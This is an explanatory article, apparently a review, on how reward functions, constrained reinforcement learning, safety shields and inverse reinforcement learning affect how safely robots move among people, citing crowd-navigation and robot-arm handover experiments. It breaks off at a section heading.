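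The update can be very fast. The model allows 25 possible movements and assumes that people act at random half the time. Suppose a concerned person would step aside and an unconcerned one would walk on. Walking on then has a probability of 0.52 for an unconcerned person and 0.02 for a concerned one, so seeing one such step raises the robot's belief that the person is unconcerned from 50 to 96 percent. While the robot and the person are still far apart, both kinds of person may move in the same way, and then the robot learns nothing about whether the person is concerned.

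The robot then keeps half a metre away from anywhere the chance of a collision is 5 percent or more. In a physical test, a small wheeled robot distinguished the two kinds of behaviour and deviated 62 percent more from its shortest path when the person was unconcerned. Amiri and Hosseinzadeh don't say how many trials this figure comes from. The method is slow to compute, and they tested it with only one person at a time.

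## Does a robot learn to count on people stepping aside?

A simulated pedestrian who follows the ORCA rule makes half of the change in velocity needed to avoid a collision and leaves the other half to the robot. If the robot keeps driving straight, the pedestrian makes half of the remaining change at each following step. After four steps, or about one second, the pedestrian has made roughly 94 percent of the correction alone.

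Early in training, the robot often gets in people's way, and they step aside. It therefore rarely receives the collision penalty, and the standard reward function has no penalty for making someone move. As a result, training does little to lower the value of driving at people. Going straight also gets the robot to its goal sooner, which earns a higher return because later rewards are discounted. The policy therefore shifts towards going straight, and people keep stepping aside.

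Suppose that the goal is eight metres away, the robot moves at 1 m/s, and a detour around everyone adds two seconds. Any collision happens halfway. Leaving out the proximity penalty, the standard reward function gives these returns:

| Route | Chance of a collision | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Around the crowd | 0 | 0.35 |
| Straight through people who step aside | 1% | 0.42 |
| Straight through people who don't | 50% | 0.13 |

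Going straight has the higher return whenever the chance of a collision is below about 14 percent. A robot that has only encountered people who step aside learns to go straight, and it has never experienced the case in the third row.

### Swapping the crowds

In an appendix to the SoNIC paper, Yao and colleagues tested what happens when such a robot meets people who ignore it. They used two versions of the same 20-person crowd, one in which people avoided the robot and one in which they didn't. They trained three robots in each version, using different random seeds, then tested every robot in both versions. Each robot ran 250 times on each of five test seeds, so each collision rate below, which combines three robots, comes from 3,750 runs. The ± figures show the spread between the three robots.

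| Training crowd | Tested among people who avoid the robot | Tested among people who ignore it |
|---|---|---|
| People avoid the robot | 0.93% ± 0.76 | 49.52% ± 0.49 |
| People ignore the robot | 0.08% ± 0.14 | 2.93% ± 0.61 |

The robots trained among people who avoided them hit someone in half their runs once people stopped avoiding them. They reached the goal in the other half and never ran out of time, so they weren't freezing when people failed to move. A robot controlled by ORCA, which is designed to leave half the avoiding to others, hit someone in 27.5 percent of runs in the crowd that ignored it.

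SoNIC's limit on intrusions into people's space and predicted paths didn't prevent the robot from depending on people to step aside, probably because people who do so help it stay within the limit.

Relying on people to step aside didn't make the robots safer among cooperative people either. These robots had about 35 collisions in 3,750 runs among cooperative people, while the robots trained among people who ignored them had about three. When a robot trained to do all the avoiding meets people who also avoid it, a mistake by one side is less likely to cause a collision.

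The test covers one training method in one simulator, but a gap of 47 percentage points is far too large to be chance. *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling* (2025), a later version of the SoNIC paper, repeats the figures and points out that people looking at their phones may not react to a robot. *HiCrowd* (2026) adds that people may overlook a small robot or notice it too late.

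### Hiding the robot during training

The usual precaution is the invisible-robot setting, in which the simulator leaves the robot out of the list of neighbours that each pedestrian avoids. Zhou and Garcke (2024), in *Learning Crowd Behaviors in Navigation with Attention-based Spatial-Temporal Graphs*, explain that a visible robot could learn an aggressive policy, heading too directly for its goal and getting too close to people. Zhou and colleagues make their robot invisible for much the same reason.

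Vaglio and colleagues call the setting in which people can't see the robot "ghost mode". They use it in training and turn it off for testing, as do Van Der Meer and colleagues. This makes the training demanding and the test fairly easy. In the SoNIC experiment, the same robots' collision rate was 2.93 percent when the test crowd didn't react to them and 0.08 percent when it did. Collision rates therefore aren't comparable between tests where people can see the robot and tests where they can't.

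Hiding the robot also makes stopping dangerous, because simulated people walk into a robot they can't see, whereas most real pedestrians would go round it. Vaglio and colleagues allow for this in their reward function. The robot loses 50 points for an "active" collision, in which it drives into someone in front of it, but only 3.5 for a "passive" one. A collision counts as passive if the robot is almost stationary, or if the person is outside a 90-degree sector in front of it. The second condition also covers a moving robot that clips someone at its side, so the robot loses fewer points for doing that than for running out of time, which loses it 9.

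An invisible robot also can't learn ordinary give and take. Two people who meet on a pavement sometimes step the same way, then both step back, until one of them makes a clear move. In *Can a mobile robot learn from a pedestrian model* (2025), researchers trained a robot in 12,000 simulated encounters with a pedestrian whose movements depended on the robot's. The robot learned to move in ways that gave the pedestrian useful cues, and a version trained to be risk-averse gave more of them. An invisible robot has no reason to learn to give such cues, because its movements can't change what a pedestrian does.

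The setting also leaves some shortcuts open. Li and Garcke (2026), in *Diffusion Policies for Short-Horizon Planning in Robot Crowd Navigation*, found that robots in a common version of CrowdNav could leave the 12-metre square where the pedestrians were and go around the crowd. Liu and colleagues' robot did this in 16 percent of its successful runs, and an ORCA robot did so in 32 percent. When Li and Garcke added walls, counted touching them as a collision and retrained Liu and colleagues' robot, its success rate fell from 87 to about 75 percent. Part of that drop may come from collisions with the walls.

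The SoNIC robots may also have avoided the crowd by leaving the square. Their crowd was the same size and in the same kind of square, and the robots trained among people who ignored them travelled 24 metres on average to reach goals 8 to 12 metres away. If many of those detours went outside the square, the 2.93 percent collision rate partly measures how well the robots avoided the crowd altogether. Such detours would not explain why the other robots hit people in half their runs.

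### Making some people respond

Shen and colleagues place their H2INT robot between the two extremes. Each simulated pedestrian has their own probability of responding to the robot, drawn from a range around the crowd's average. A pedestrian can respond only when the robot is within their field of view and close enough. Pedestrians switch between responding and ignoring only after several consecutive signals, so that they don't change their behaviour at every step. Those who respond treat the robot as another neighbour to avoid under ORCA.

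The robot isn't told which people are responding to it and has to infer this from how their positions change. During training, the average probability that a person responds falls in stages from 0.8 to zero.

Shen and colleagues then tested H2INT and several other robots in crowds of 20, with 500 runs per condition. The table shows collision rates.

| Average chance of responding | ORCA robot | Liu and colleagues' robot | H2INT |
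|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 3% | 6% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 9% | 14% | 3% |
| 0.3 | 22% | 18% | 6% |
| 0 | 30% | 11% | 5% |

The ORCA robot's collisions rise steadily as people help less, as one would expect from a rule that relies on their help. Liu and colleagues' robot, by contrast, collided more often when 30 percent of people tended to respond to it than when nobody did. Its designers had trained it among people who never reacted. A mixed crowd may have been harder for it to predict, because the same move makes one person step aside and has no effect on the next.

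If that is right, a crowd that ignores the robot isn't the hardest test, and a robot trained only in the invisible setting may be less prepared for a real crowd than its results suggest. But Shen and colleagues don't discuss the pattern, and it could be a mistake in the tables, because another robot, DS-RNN, has identical values on all six published measures in the 0.5 crowd and the crowd where nobody responded.

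H2INT had the lowest collision rate in every condition, but the experiment doesn't show that varied responsiveness was the reason. The published comparisons between versions of H2INT change parts of its neural network but not the training crowd. Shen and colleagues did train one robot without the gradual reduction in responsiveness, and it learned more slowly and less steadily, but they don't report how often it hit people. A direct test would train the same network in three crowds, one where everyone responds to the robot, one where no one does and one where only some people do, and compare the results.

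### Penalizing the robot for disturbing people

Changing the training crowd teaches the robot not to depend on people, but it still doesn't penalize the robot for making them move. Nishimura and Yonetani added such a penalty for a robot that can beep. In their simulator, a beep makes people within one metre turn away from the robot. If the nearest person is d metres away, a beep within that range costs

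0.2 × (1 − d) points.

The penalty for beeping at someone half a metre away is 0.1, about the same as for one second of delay near the goal. Beeping therefore increases the total reward if it saves more than about a second.

They compared this robot with the EPFL group's SARL, which can't beep, in 500 runs for each crowd size.

| People | Collisions, with beeps | Collisions, without | Timeouts, with beeps | Timeouts, without |
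|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.0% | 3.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 8.6% | 4.6% | 0.4% | 3.2% |
| 15 | 11.8% | 6.4% | 0.2% | 15.8% |
| 20 | 9.4% | 18.4% | 0% | 11.6% |

Beeping almost eliminated timeouts. Averaged over the four crowd sizes, collisions were about as common with beeping as without it, but the beeping robot hit people nearly twice as often in the crowds of 10 and 15.

The table shows the effect of being able to beep but little about the effect of the penalty, because Nishimura and Yonetani didn't test a robot that could beep without a penalty. They tried four penalty sizes, and larger penalties didn't consistently reduce beeping. In the crowd of 20, smaller penalties lowered the success rate. Nishimura and Yonetani suggest that too much beeping is counterproductive in that crowd because people have little room to move away.

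A beep is easy to penalize because it is a separate action. Most robots make people move just by approaching, so the reward function needs an estimate of what people would have done without the robot. In *Evaluating Robot Influence on Pedestrian Behavior Models for Crowd Simulation and Benchmarking*, Agrawal, Dengler and Bennewitz (2024) calculate this for simulated pedestrians, who move as if forces were pulling them towards their goal and pushing them away from other people and the robot. At every step, the program works out where each pedestrian would go with the robot's force and without it. The distance between the two positions measures how much the robot disturbs the pedestrian, and the robot loses points in proportion to it.

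The researchers fitted the forces to recordings of real people near a robot. When the model treated the robot as another pedestrian, its predictions were off by 0.75 m on average. Giving the robot its own force reduced the error to 0.59 m.

They then trained one robot with the disturbance penalty and one without, and ran both 100 times in each of five scenes. They measured how far people's whole paths departed from those they would have taken without the robot's influence.

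| Scene | Path disturbance, no penalty | Path disturbance, with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Moving along with two-way foot traffic | 0.78 m | 0.69 m |
| Crossing streams of people | 1.32 m | 1.25 m |
| Cutting across two-way traffic | 0.72 m | 0.68 m |
| Escaping from a closing circle | 4.43 m | 4.72 m |
| Passing through a standing crowd | 0.79 m | 0.70 m |

The penalty reduced disturbance by 5 to 12 percent in four scenes, and the reduction was statistically significant in the first and last. In the closing circle, people approach from every side and the robot can't get out without affecting someone. In the first scene, the penalty reduced disturbance even though the robot came slightly closer to people at its nearest point (1.42 m with the penalty, 1.49 m without).

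A disturbance penalty protects people who would step aside for the robot, but not those who don't notice it. They walk the same path with or without it, so the measured disturbance is zero even if the robot is about to hit them. Training with an invisible robot protects people who wouldn't step aside, but an engineer can't simply add the penalty to that training, because nobody changes path for a robot they can't see and the penalty would always be zero. A crowd like the one used for H2INT, in which some people respond to the robot and others don't, would give the robot experience of both.

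### When a robot has to be assertive

A robot that never makes anyone move may never get through a dense crowd. In Nishimura and Yonetani's densest crowd, with one person for every two and a half square metres, SARL could only wait or go around people, and it ran out of time in more than a tenth of its runs. The SoNIC robots that were trained among people who ignored them reached their goals in 99.92 percent of runs once people could see them, but their crowd was sparser, with about one person for every seven square metres.

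If people are standing just inside a lift door with space behind them, a robot that always gives way has to wait for the next lift. *Reinforcement Learning based Voice Interaction to Clear Path for Robots* (2022) therefore rewards the robot for beeping in that situation, while still penalizing it for collisions and for getting uncomfortably close to people.

Beeping to ask people to move is safer than driving at them, provided the robot waits to see whether they do. If someone doesn't hear the beep, a stationary robot loses a second or two, while a moving one may hit them. Nishimura and Yonetani's robot couldn't beep while standing still. Its 17 possible actions were standing still in silence and moving at full speed in one of eight directions, with or without a beep. Every simulated person in range also reacted to the beep, so the robot had no chance to learn what to do when someone doesn't.

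## Do larger penalties or hard limits solve the problem?

A larger collision penalty lowers the collision risk worth taking, but it can also make standing still the best policy. Suppose an engineer gives 1 point for reaching the goal and deducts 99 for a collision, so that an attempt is worthwhile only if the chance of collision is below 1 percent. In a crowd where the safest way through carries a 2 percent risk, an attempt earns 0.98 × 1 − 0.02 × 99, or −1 point on average, while standing still earns zero. More training won't get this robot moving, because standing still has the higher return. Yao and colleagues' SoNIC robot hit someone in about 3 percent of runs in a crowd that ignored it, so under this reward it would have scored higher by standing still.

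Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem. Trautman and Krause described it in *Unfreezing the robot* (2010) for conventional planners, which search for a safe path instead of learning a policy. Once a crowd becomes complicated enough, the planner rates every way forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless detours even though a usable path typically exists. Learned policies often freeze too, according to the survey *Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments* (2026).

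Researchers had tried to keep robots from freezing by predicting each person's path more accurately, or by capping the planner's uncertainty about it. Trautman and Krause argued that neither approach did much to address the cause. People get through crowds by making room for one another, so a planner that doesn't account for people reacting to the robot will often find no gap. Their own model learned from recordings how people's paths depend on each other. On data from pedestrians entering and leaving a building, it did as well as the pedestrians or better.

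However, a robot that expects people to make room is dangerous when they don't. For example, the SoNIC robots trained among cooperative people hit someone in half their runs. A model fitted to recordings is probably safer than a simulator in which everyone gives way, because some people in the recordings don't. But people may make less room for a robot than for each other.

### Turning the weight up or down

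Soualhi and colleagues tested larger penalties by varying the weight on their graded field around people, using the circle scenario and both of their navigation methods. As the weight rose, the robots kept further away from people, had more time before a possible collision and spent less time within 0.45 m of anyone. When the weight was too large, the robots reached their goals less often because they passed up narrow but usable gaps. The researchers chose a weight of 15.

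The field's only lasting penalty is the small amount that discounting leaves at each step, which grows with the weight. With an intrusion cost of 0.3, this penalty is 0.045 points per step at a weight of 15 and 0.18 at a weight of 60. The robot can earn at most about 0.25 points per step for progress, so at large weights the penalty for being in a crowd at all becomes significant. That may be why success fell, though a large weight could also have made learning noisier.

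*Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* (Zhang, Xu and Aggarwal, 2026) instead reduces the penalty in dense crowds. Its reward function adds up a penalty for each person nearby, then multiplies the total by a factor that shrinks as the number of people grows. Without this factor, the total would grow with the crowd until it outweighed the reward for reaching the goal.

The robot was trained among 11 to 16 people in a square with 3-metre sides and tested with up to 21, which is more than two people per square metre and about 17 times the density of SoNIC's crowd. It reached its goal in over 99 percent of runs, but in only 86 percent did it do so without touching anyone. A robot controlled by ORCA stayed safe in these crowds but froze much more often. A robot this persistent might be acceptable if it were light and slow, but the reward function doesn't account for weight or speed.

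### How a limit works

In constrained reinforcement learning, the engineer writes two scores. The reward measures how well the robot does its task, and the cost measures harm, such as the number of collisions. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return among those whose expected cost per run stays within a limit, d. The usual method combines the two into

return − λ × (cost − d).

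The number λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, is the price of one unit of cost. After each batch of runs, the training program changes it:

new λ = old λ + step size × (average cost − d).

The price rises while the robot exceeds the limit and falls while it has room to spare, but never drops below zero.

In this example, the robot has two routes, and the limit is 0.4. The starting penalty weight of 0.1 and the step size of 0.0016 below come from SoNIC, but the returns and costs are invented.

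| Route | Return | Cost | Score at λ = 0.1 | Score at λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the crowd | 26 | 1.4 | 25.90 | 25.50 |
| Around the crowd | 25.5 | 0.2 | 25.52 | 25.60 |

At first the robot goes through the crowd. Its cost is 1.0 over the limit, so λ rises by 0.0016 per update. After about 200 updates, λ passes 0.42 and the route around the crowd scores higher, so the robot switches. Its cost then drops below the limit, and λ slowly falls until the route through the crowd scores higher again. In the long run, λ stays near 0.42 and the robot goes through the crowd about one time in six, which brings its average cost to exactly 0.4.

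So the hard limit applies only to the average across runs. The robot satisfies it even though one run in six has a cost of 1.4, more than three times the limit. A real robot has many routes to choose from and may find one with a cost of 0.4 every time, but the method doesn't require it to.

In this example, constrained learning ends up close to an ordinary penalty. Once λ has settled, the robot maximizes its reward minus 0.42 per unit of cost, a number an engineer could in principle have found by trial and error. The advantage of constrained learning is that the engineer chooses how much harm to allow, which people can discuss, and the program works out the penalty.

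### Limiting closeness instead of collisions

Yao and colleagues argue that collisions, the obvious cost for a robot in a crowd, make a poor training signal. A collision comes only at the end of a run, and most runs have none, so the robot gets little information about which earlier move was the mistake. They therefore limited how far the robot could enter a buffer around each person. The buffer extends 25 cm beyond the point of contact, with further zones around the person's predicted positions over the next two steps. The cost at each step is 2.5 times the deepest intrusion in metres. Their main limit, a total cost of 0.4 per run, allows about 16 cm of intrusion summed over all steps.

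The reward for arriving, colliding and making progress stayed as it was. The researchers compared three ways of handling the rest.

| Training method | Collision rate | Average successful trip |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty for entering the buffer | 5.09% ± 0.61 | 13.47 s |
| Limit on collisions | 5.71% ± 1.00 | 19.94 s |
| Limit on entering the buffer | 2.93% ± 0.61 | 17.54 s |

Yao and colleagues set the collision limit at 3 percent, but robots trained under it collided almost twice that often. They were also the slowest, so the limit made them more hesitant without making them safer. Robots trained with a limit on buffer entry had a collision rate close to 3 percent.

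The comparison with the fixed penalty is less conclusive. That penalty equaled the cost, which amounts to holding λ at 1. SoNIC's λ could rise, and its longer trips suggest it ended up well above 1, although the paper doesn't report the final value. A larger fixed penalty might have done just as well. The experiment shows that constrained training found a good weight and the one fixed weight the researchers tried was too small.

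They also trained a robot at each of five cost limits and tested each one 1,250 times.

| Cost limit | Collision rate | Average successful trip | Average path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 6.24% | 12.97 s | 19.5 m |
| 1.0 | 5.68% | 13.53 s | 20.2 m |
| 0.8 | 5.44% | 13.60 s | 20.3 m |
| 0.6 | 3.04% | 16.16 s | 23.0 m |
| 0.4 | 2.80% | 18.52 s | 25.2 m |

Tightening the limit from 1.2 to 0.4 cut collisions by more than half and added five and a half seconds to the trip. Each extra second prevented about one collision per 160 trips. A robot maximizing the standard reward function would not make this trade, because it would accept one extra collision in every 12 or 32 passes, depending on the discounting, to save one second.

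Most of the improvement came from lowering the limit from 0.8 to 0.6. Lowering it from 0.6 to 0.4 added another 2.4 seconds and reduced collisions by a quarter of a percentage point, well within the margin of error. Yao and colleagues recommend the lowest limit at which training still works, but a hospital that needs its deliveries on time could reasonably choose 0.6. Some of the extra distance at low limits may also come from detours outside the square.

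A limit that the robot meets in training may not hold elsewhere. In the crowd with rushing people, SoNIC's collision rate rose to 12.75 percent, and the time it spent in people's paths rose from 2.7 to 6.8 percent. It still did better than the robot with the fixed penalty, which had a collision rate of 19.5 percent. The limit on collisions also looked more useful here, with a rate of 17.3 percent. But λ changes only during training, and the finished robot cannot detect that it is exceeding its limit.

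### When limits did worse than a tuned reward

Mulkana and colleagues found that two constrained methods did much worse in handovers than ContactRL, their arm with four tuned reward terms. The first method, SAC-Lagrangian, adjusts a multiplier much as SoNIC does. The second, constrained policy optimization (CPO), restricts each training update so that the predicted cost stays within the limit.

| Method | Successful handovers | Rate of contacts over 50 N | Mean force | Average time |
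|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned reward | 87% | 0.20% | 9.9 N | 0.50 s |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 56% | 0.20% | 14.8 N | 1.08 s |
| CPO | 33% | 2.41% | 6.1 N | 0.35 s |

The violation rates are only a rough guide, because the paper also reports seven violations for CPO in 1,000 runs, which would be 0.7 percent. The success rates differ enough to make the order clear. SAC-Lagrangian kept hard contacts as rare as the tuned reward did, but it took twice as long and failed in almost half its runs.

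The result most likely differs from SoNIC's because the force signal comes so late. Force on the palm is zero until contact, and contact usually ends the run. SoNIC's limit on collisions has the same weakness and also did badly. ContactRL's proximity term guides the arm long before contact, as the buffer does for SoNIC.

An arm can also satisfy a force limit by doing nothing, since it exerts no force if it never touches the hand. In SoNIC's crowd, people can't see the robot, so they walk into its buffer even when it stands still. That probably kept SoNIC's training from producing a robot that freezes.

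Each paper's own method performed best, and researchers usually tune their own method more carefully than the ones they compare it with. Mulkana and colleagues don't give the cost limits for the two constrained methods or say how they tuned them. A fairer test would limit something the arm can control before contact, such as its speed within ten centimetres of the hand. If the constrained arm then did as well as the tuned one, the problem would have been the choice of cost.

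Another arm study suggests that sparse signals may not be the only obstacle. *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Thumm, Pelat and Althoff, 2023) used a Lagrangian method to limit how often a simulated arm needed an emergency stop near a person. These stops can happen at any point in a run, so the signal was less sparse than contact force. Even after extensive tuning, the arm didn't learn to do the task well with few stops. The researchers attributed this to the complexity of the task. The same method had reduced wrong button presses in a simpler benchmark.

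### Checking every movement

A safety shield is a separate program that checks each action the learned policy proposes before the motors carry it out, so it works on single movements instead of averages. In *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, Thumm and Althoff (2022) built one for a six-jointed arm. It uses speed and separation monitoring, an approach from industrial robot standards in which the robot must stop completely before a person can touch it.

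The policy chooses a new target for the joints every 200 milliseconds, and the shield checks the movement every 4 milliseconds, as follows:

1. It plans the next short piece of the movement, followed by an emergency stop.
2. It calculates all the space the arm would pass through before coming to rest.
3. It calculates all the space the person could reach in the same time, assuming that no joint moves faster than 2 m/s.
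4. If the two spaces don't overlap, the arm makes the short movement. If they do, it carries out the emergency stop that it checked last time.

The arm starts at rest and begins a movement only when it has a stop that has already passed the check, so it can always stop safely.

With the published settings, the arm needs about 0.225 seconds to stop from its top joint speed of 2 radians per second. A hand moving at 2 m/s covers 45 cm in that time, so the shield starts braking when the hand is about 45 cm from the arm's path, plus a margin for measurement error. A slower arm stops sooner, so it can work closer to people.

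Thumm and Althoff tested the shield in simulation with a motion-captured person who walks up to a table and works with a wrench. In one experiment, the person stood in the arm's shortest path, so the arm had to go around them or wait. Without the shield, the arm hit the person in almost every run during the first half of training and in about a quarter of runs by the end, and it never learned to reach the goal. With the shield, the arm had no collisions while moving and learned to go around the person.

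The unshielded arm's reward may have contributed to its failure. The arm loses 1 point at each step until it reaches the goal, and a collision ends the run. Taken literally, this means the arm loses 10 points if it hits the person after ten steps, but about 30 if it spends 30 steps going around them. The collision has the higher return, unless the training program also counts the points the arm would have lost if the run had continued. In their random-goal experiment, Thumm and Althoff tried adding a large collision penalty and letting the policy act more often, but neither helped.

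The shield improved learning because it replaced collisions with delays. When the arm heads for the person, the shield stops it, and the arm loses another point for every step it waits. Going around the person then earns a higher return, even though the reward function still has no term for people. The run also continues after the stop, so the arm can try another path and learn from the result.

The benefit was smaller when the goals were random. The unshielded arm hit the person in about 20 percent of runs and the shielded arm never hit the person while moving, but both reached the goal about 65 percent of the time. When the shielded arm timed out, the person was usually blocking the way to the goal.

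### Shields that allow contact

For handovers, Thumm and colleagues use *Human-Robot Gym*'s power and force limiting mode, which slows the arm to 5 mm/s before contact. This mode uses the same check for possible collisions as the stopping mode, so the arm can move at full speed when nobody is within reach.

Allowing gentle contact can also keep a robot from freezing. *Researchers develop human-aware motion planning algorithm* (Crowe, 2021) describes an MIT robot that helps people put on a jacket. The robot treats a movement as safe if it either avoids the person or touches them with little impact. Because the person's arm might move up or down, the robot looks for a path that is safe in both cases. If it had to avoid all contact in both cases, it might find no path.

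Mulkana and colleagues limit kinetic energy. Their shield smooths the policy's commands and then makes sure that

½ × m × v² ≤ 0.30 joules,

where m is 0.93 kg and v is the speed of the gripper. That allows about 0.8 m/s. If the policy asks for more, the shield reduces the speed and keeps the direction. In 360 real handovers with 12 people, the force into the palm stayed below 10 N. Since the researchers didn't try the arm on people without the shield, the result can't show how much of this gentleness came from the shield and how much from the training.

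The claim that the energy limit guarantees a force of at most 50 N depends on how far the hand gives way. If the hand stops the gripper over 1 cm, 0.30 joules produces an average force of 30 N. If it gives only 5 mm, the average is 60 N and the peak is higher. The 0.93 kg is also roughly the mass of the gripper alone, and the moving arm behind it adds energy. The limit also doesn't stop the arm from pressing on a trapped hand, because the arm is barely moving and so has little kinetic energy.

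In 30 test reaches, the shielded arm came within a centimetre of the target only half the time, and some participants adjusted their hands to help it. Mulkana and colleagues attribute this inaccuracy partly to differences between the simulator and the real arm, and partly to the shield suppressing small corrections near the target. A cap of 0.8 m/s shouldn't affect slow corrections, so the simulator or the smoothing seems a more likely cause.

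### What the guarantees assume

A shield's guarantee is a proof about a model of the robot and the person, so it holds only where the model matches how they actually behave.

| Shield | Sensing | The person's speed | Stopping or slowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed and separation monitoring | Knows where every joint of the person is, within a fixed error | At most 2 m/s for any joint | The arm follows its braking path exactly, and a stopped arm is safe |
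| Power and force limiting | Knows the position and speed of each body part | Within a fixed maximum | The arm slows to 5 mm/s in time, and contact at that speed is painless |
| Energy limit | Doesn't track the person at all | Ignored | The gripper's speed and mass are correct, and the hand gives way enough |

Outside a laboratory, the weakest assumption is probably that the robot's sensors detect everyone nearby. Yao and colleagues report that their real robot sometimes failed because its laser scanner missed people or responded badly to changes in light. A shield can't stop the robot for a person the sensors haven't detected. It could treat every hidden area as if someone might be in it, but it would then stop the robot much more often. In the benchmark part of their 2023 study, Thumm and colleagues avoided this problem by giving the shield the exact position of every obstacle, including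 those hidden from the robot's sensors.

The speed assumption can fail when someone stumbles or snatches at something. At 3 m/s, a hand covers about 68 cm while the arm stops from full speed, which is 22 cm more than the shield allows for. The energy limit can fail by a wider margin. If a hand moves towards the gripper at 1 m/s and the gripper moves towards the hand at 0.8 m/s, they meet at 1.8 m/s, and the impact has about five times the energy it would have if the hand were still.

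Stopping is also not always safe. In about a tenth of the runs with random goals, the simulated person walked into the stationary arm. Thumm and Althoff count this as a safe collision, as the standard does, and it probably would be safe with a bulky padded arm. A mobile robot that stops in a doorway or on a road may create a new danger, and a robot that balances on two wheels has to keep moving to stay upright.

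### What remains if the reward is still faulty

A shield prevents the collisions it was built to prevent, but the policy underneath may keep choosing actions that would cause them. In Thumm and colleagues' 2023 experiments, a shielded arm still needed an emergency stop in 2.5 percent of its steps after training. The arm brakes abruptly near a person at each stop, so the person may not feel reassured by its perfect safety record.

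Penalizing the robot for triggering the shield brings back the problem of choosing a weight. In a test with a simulated wheeled robot, a penalty of 0.01 points per stop had no effect. With a penalty of 0.1, the robot put avoiding the shield above everything else and performed its task much worse.

A better remedy was to check the policy's whole 200-millisecond action in advance. If the action might lead to an emergency stop, the program replaced it with either a random action that passed the check or the closest action that did. Both versions cut emergency stops on the arm to about 0.25 percent of steps, with little or no loss in performance. Random replacement worked much worse in the wheeled robot's tests because the program often couldn't find an action that passed.

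These corrections make the robot move more smoothly, but they don't teach the policy to leave people room. If the reward function ignores comfort, it still favors passing as close as the shield allows. A shield also makes this fault harder to find, because the collision rate, the usual measure, is zero whether the policy is good or bad. Engineers can still compare policies by counting how often the shield overrides each one, or by running them in simulation without it.

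The difference matters when a shield fails. Suppose the shield misses one person in every 1,000 encounters. If the policy by itself would hit people in 20 percent of encounters, the robot hits someone about once in 5,000 encounters. If the policy would do so in only 1 percent, the rate falls to about once in 100,000. These figures assume that the policy can still detect the person the shield missed. If both programs rely on the same camera, the policy will probably miss that person too, and a better reward function won't help.

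## Can a robot learn a reward that takes people into account?

An engineer who writes a reward function by hand can penalize only the harms they think of. Some researchers therefore have the robot estimate the reward from people's behaviour, their corrections and ratings, or video. Others have a language model write the reward function.

### Inferring what a person wants from what they do

Inverse reinforcement learning starts with behaviour and searches for a reward function that would explain it, whereas ordinary training searches for behaviour that scores well under a given reward function.

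Suppose a pedestrian can pass a robot at 0.3 m and arrive in eight seconds, or pass it at 1 m and arrive in nine. Each second costs them one point, and the closer pass costs another c points. If people choose each option with a probability proportional to exp(reward), the chance that they take the longer route is

1 / (1 + exp(1 − c)).

A pedestrian who takes it half the time has a c of 1, and one who takes it nine times in ten has a c of about 3.2. This gives the robot a value for personal space that no engineer chose. The value may be wrong, though, because many reward functions can explain the same behaviour. For example, the pedestrian might have been avoiding a wet patch on the floor.

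Most versions of the method learn from recordings. A robot that shares a crosswalk with someone also changes what that person does, so recordings made with a different robot can mislead it. Mao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Scenarios via Bi-level Optimization*, a study from May 2026, had the robot learn while it interacted. In their simulated crosswalk, a robot and a person cross each other's paths, each heading for its own goal. Both lose points for a collision, and the researchers expect the robot to respect the person's right of way. Training repeats three steps:

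1. The robot interacts with the person and records what both of them do.
2. It adjusts its estimate of the person's reward until the behaviour it predicts matches the recording.
3. It adjusts its own behaviour to earn more of its own reward, given how it now expects the person to act.

The table compares the final returns with those of other methods, averaged over ten runs. Returns closer to zero are better.

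| What the robot works from | Robot's return | Person's return |
|---|---|---|
| Both true reward functions | −20.2 | −13.0 |
| Its own interactions (Mao and colleagues) | −21.1 | −13.2 |
| The assumption that it and the person have the same reward | −54.2 | −38.1 |
| Recordings of the person with an untrained robot | −101.5 | −41.4 |

During training, collisions rose and then fell. At first the robot and the person both moved unpredictably and rarely met. As the estimated rewards improved, both headed more directly for their goals and collided more often. Later they learned to avoid each other, and after about 100 rounds they usually arrived without colliding. Stopping training early could therefore leave a robot more dangerous than an untrained one.

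However, the early part of that curve is weak evidence about collisions with real pedestrians. Mao and colleagues measured collisions with a simulated person, who acted on the robot's current estimate of the person's reward. That estimate began as a random guess, so the simulated person at first moved at random, which a real pedestrian wouldn't do.

Mao and colleagues take the fall in collisions as evidence that the robot learned to respect the right of way. But a pedestrian who always stops for the robot also avoids collisions, so a low collision rate doesn't show who gave way. The person's return is better evidence. It was almost as high as when the robot knew both rewards, so the person probably wasn't losing much time waiting.

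The robot also received its own reward throughout training, including the collision penalty, so it didn't have to discover that hitting people is bad. It had to infer only the person's reward. Knowing what a pedestrian wants helps a robot predict where they will go, but the robot's own reward still determines whether it makes room for them.

### Learning from a push

A person can also correct a robot by pushing it. Many robot arms give way like a spring when pushed, which protects the person, but then return to their original path as if the push had been an accident. Robohub's *Learning robot objectives from physical human interaction* (2018) describes a method by Andrea Bajcsy, Dylan Losey and colleagues that treats the push as evidence that the robot's objective was wrong.

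The robot's reward is a weighted sum of features, such as its distance from the person, the table and the goal. When someone pushes the arm, the program bends the planned path in the direction of the push and takes the result as the path the person wanted. It then updates each weight:

new weight = old weight + step size × (feature total on the person's path − feature total on the robot's path).

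Suppose the push moves four points on the path 15 cm further from the person's shoulder. The total distance from the person rises by 0.6 m, so with a step size of 0.5, the weight on that distance rises by 0.3. The arm plans the rest of its movement with the new weights and keeps further away without another push.

If the same push also lifts the arm, the robot also learns to stay away from the table, which the person may not have intended. To address this, the researchers had the robot update only one weight at a time in a later study.

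Ten people tried the original method on a real robot arm that started with a faulty objective. They had to teach it to keep a cup upright, move closer to a table and avoid passing over a laptop. The learning arm did the tasks better than an arm that only gave way when pushed, and people spent less time and effort correcting it.

None of the three tasks was about protecting the person, and the method has some weaknesses for that purpose. The arm learns only after it has come close enough for the person to push it, and it learns nothing if they pull their hand away instead. The robot can also change only the weights of features that an engineer has listed, so if distance from people isn't one of them, pushing can't teach the robot to keep its distance.

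### Treating a written reward as evidence

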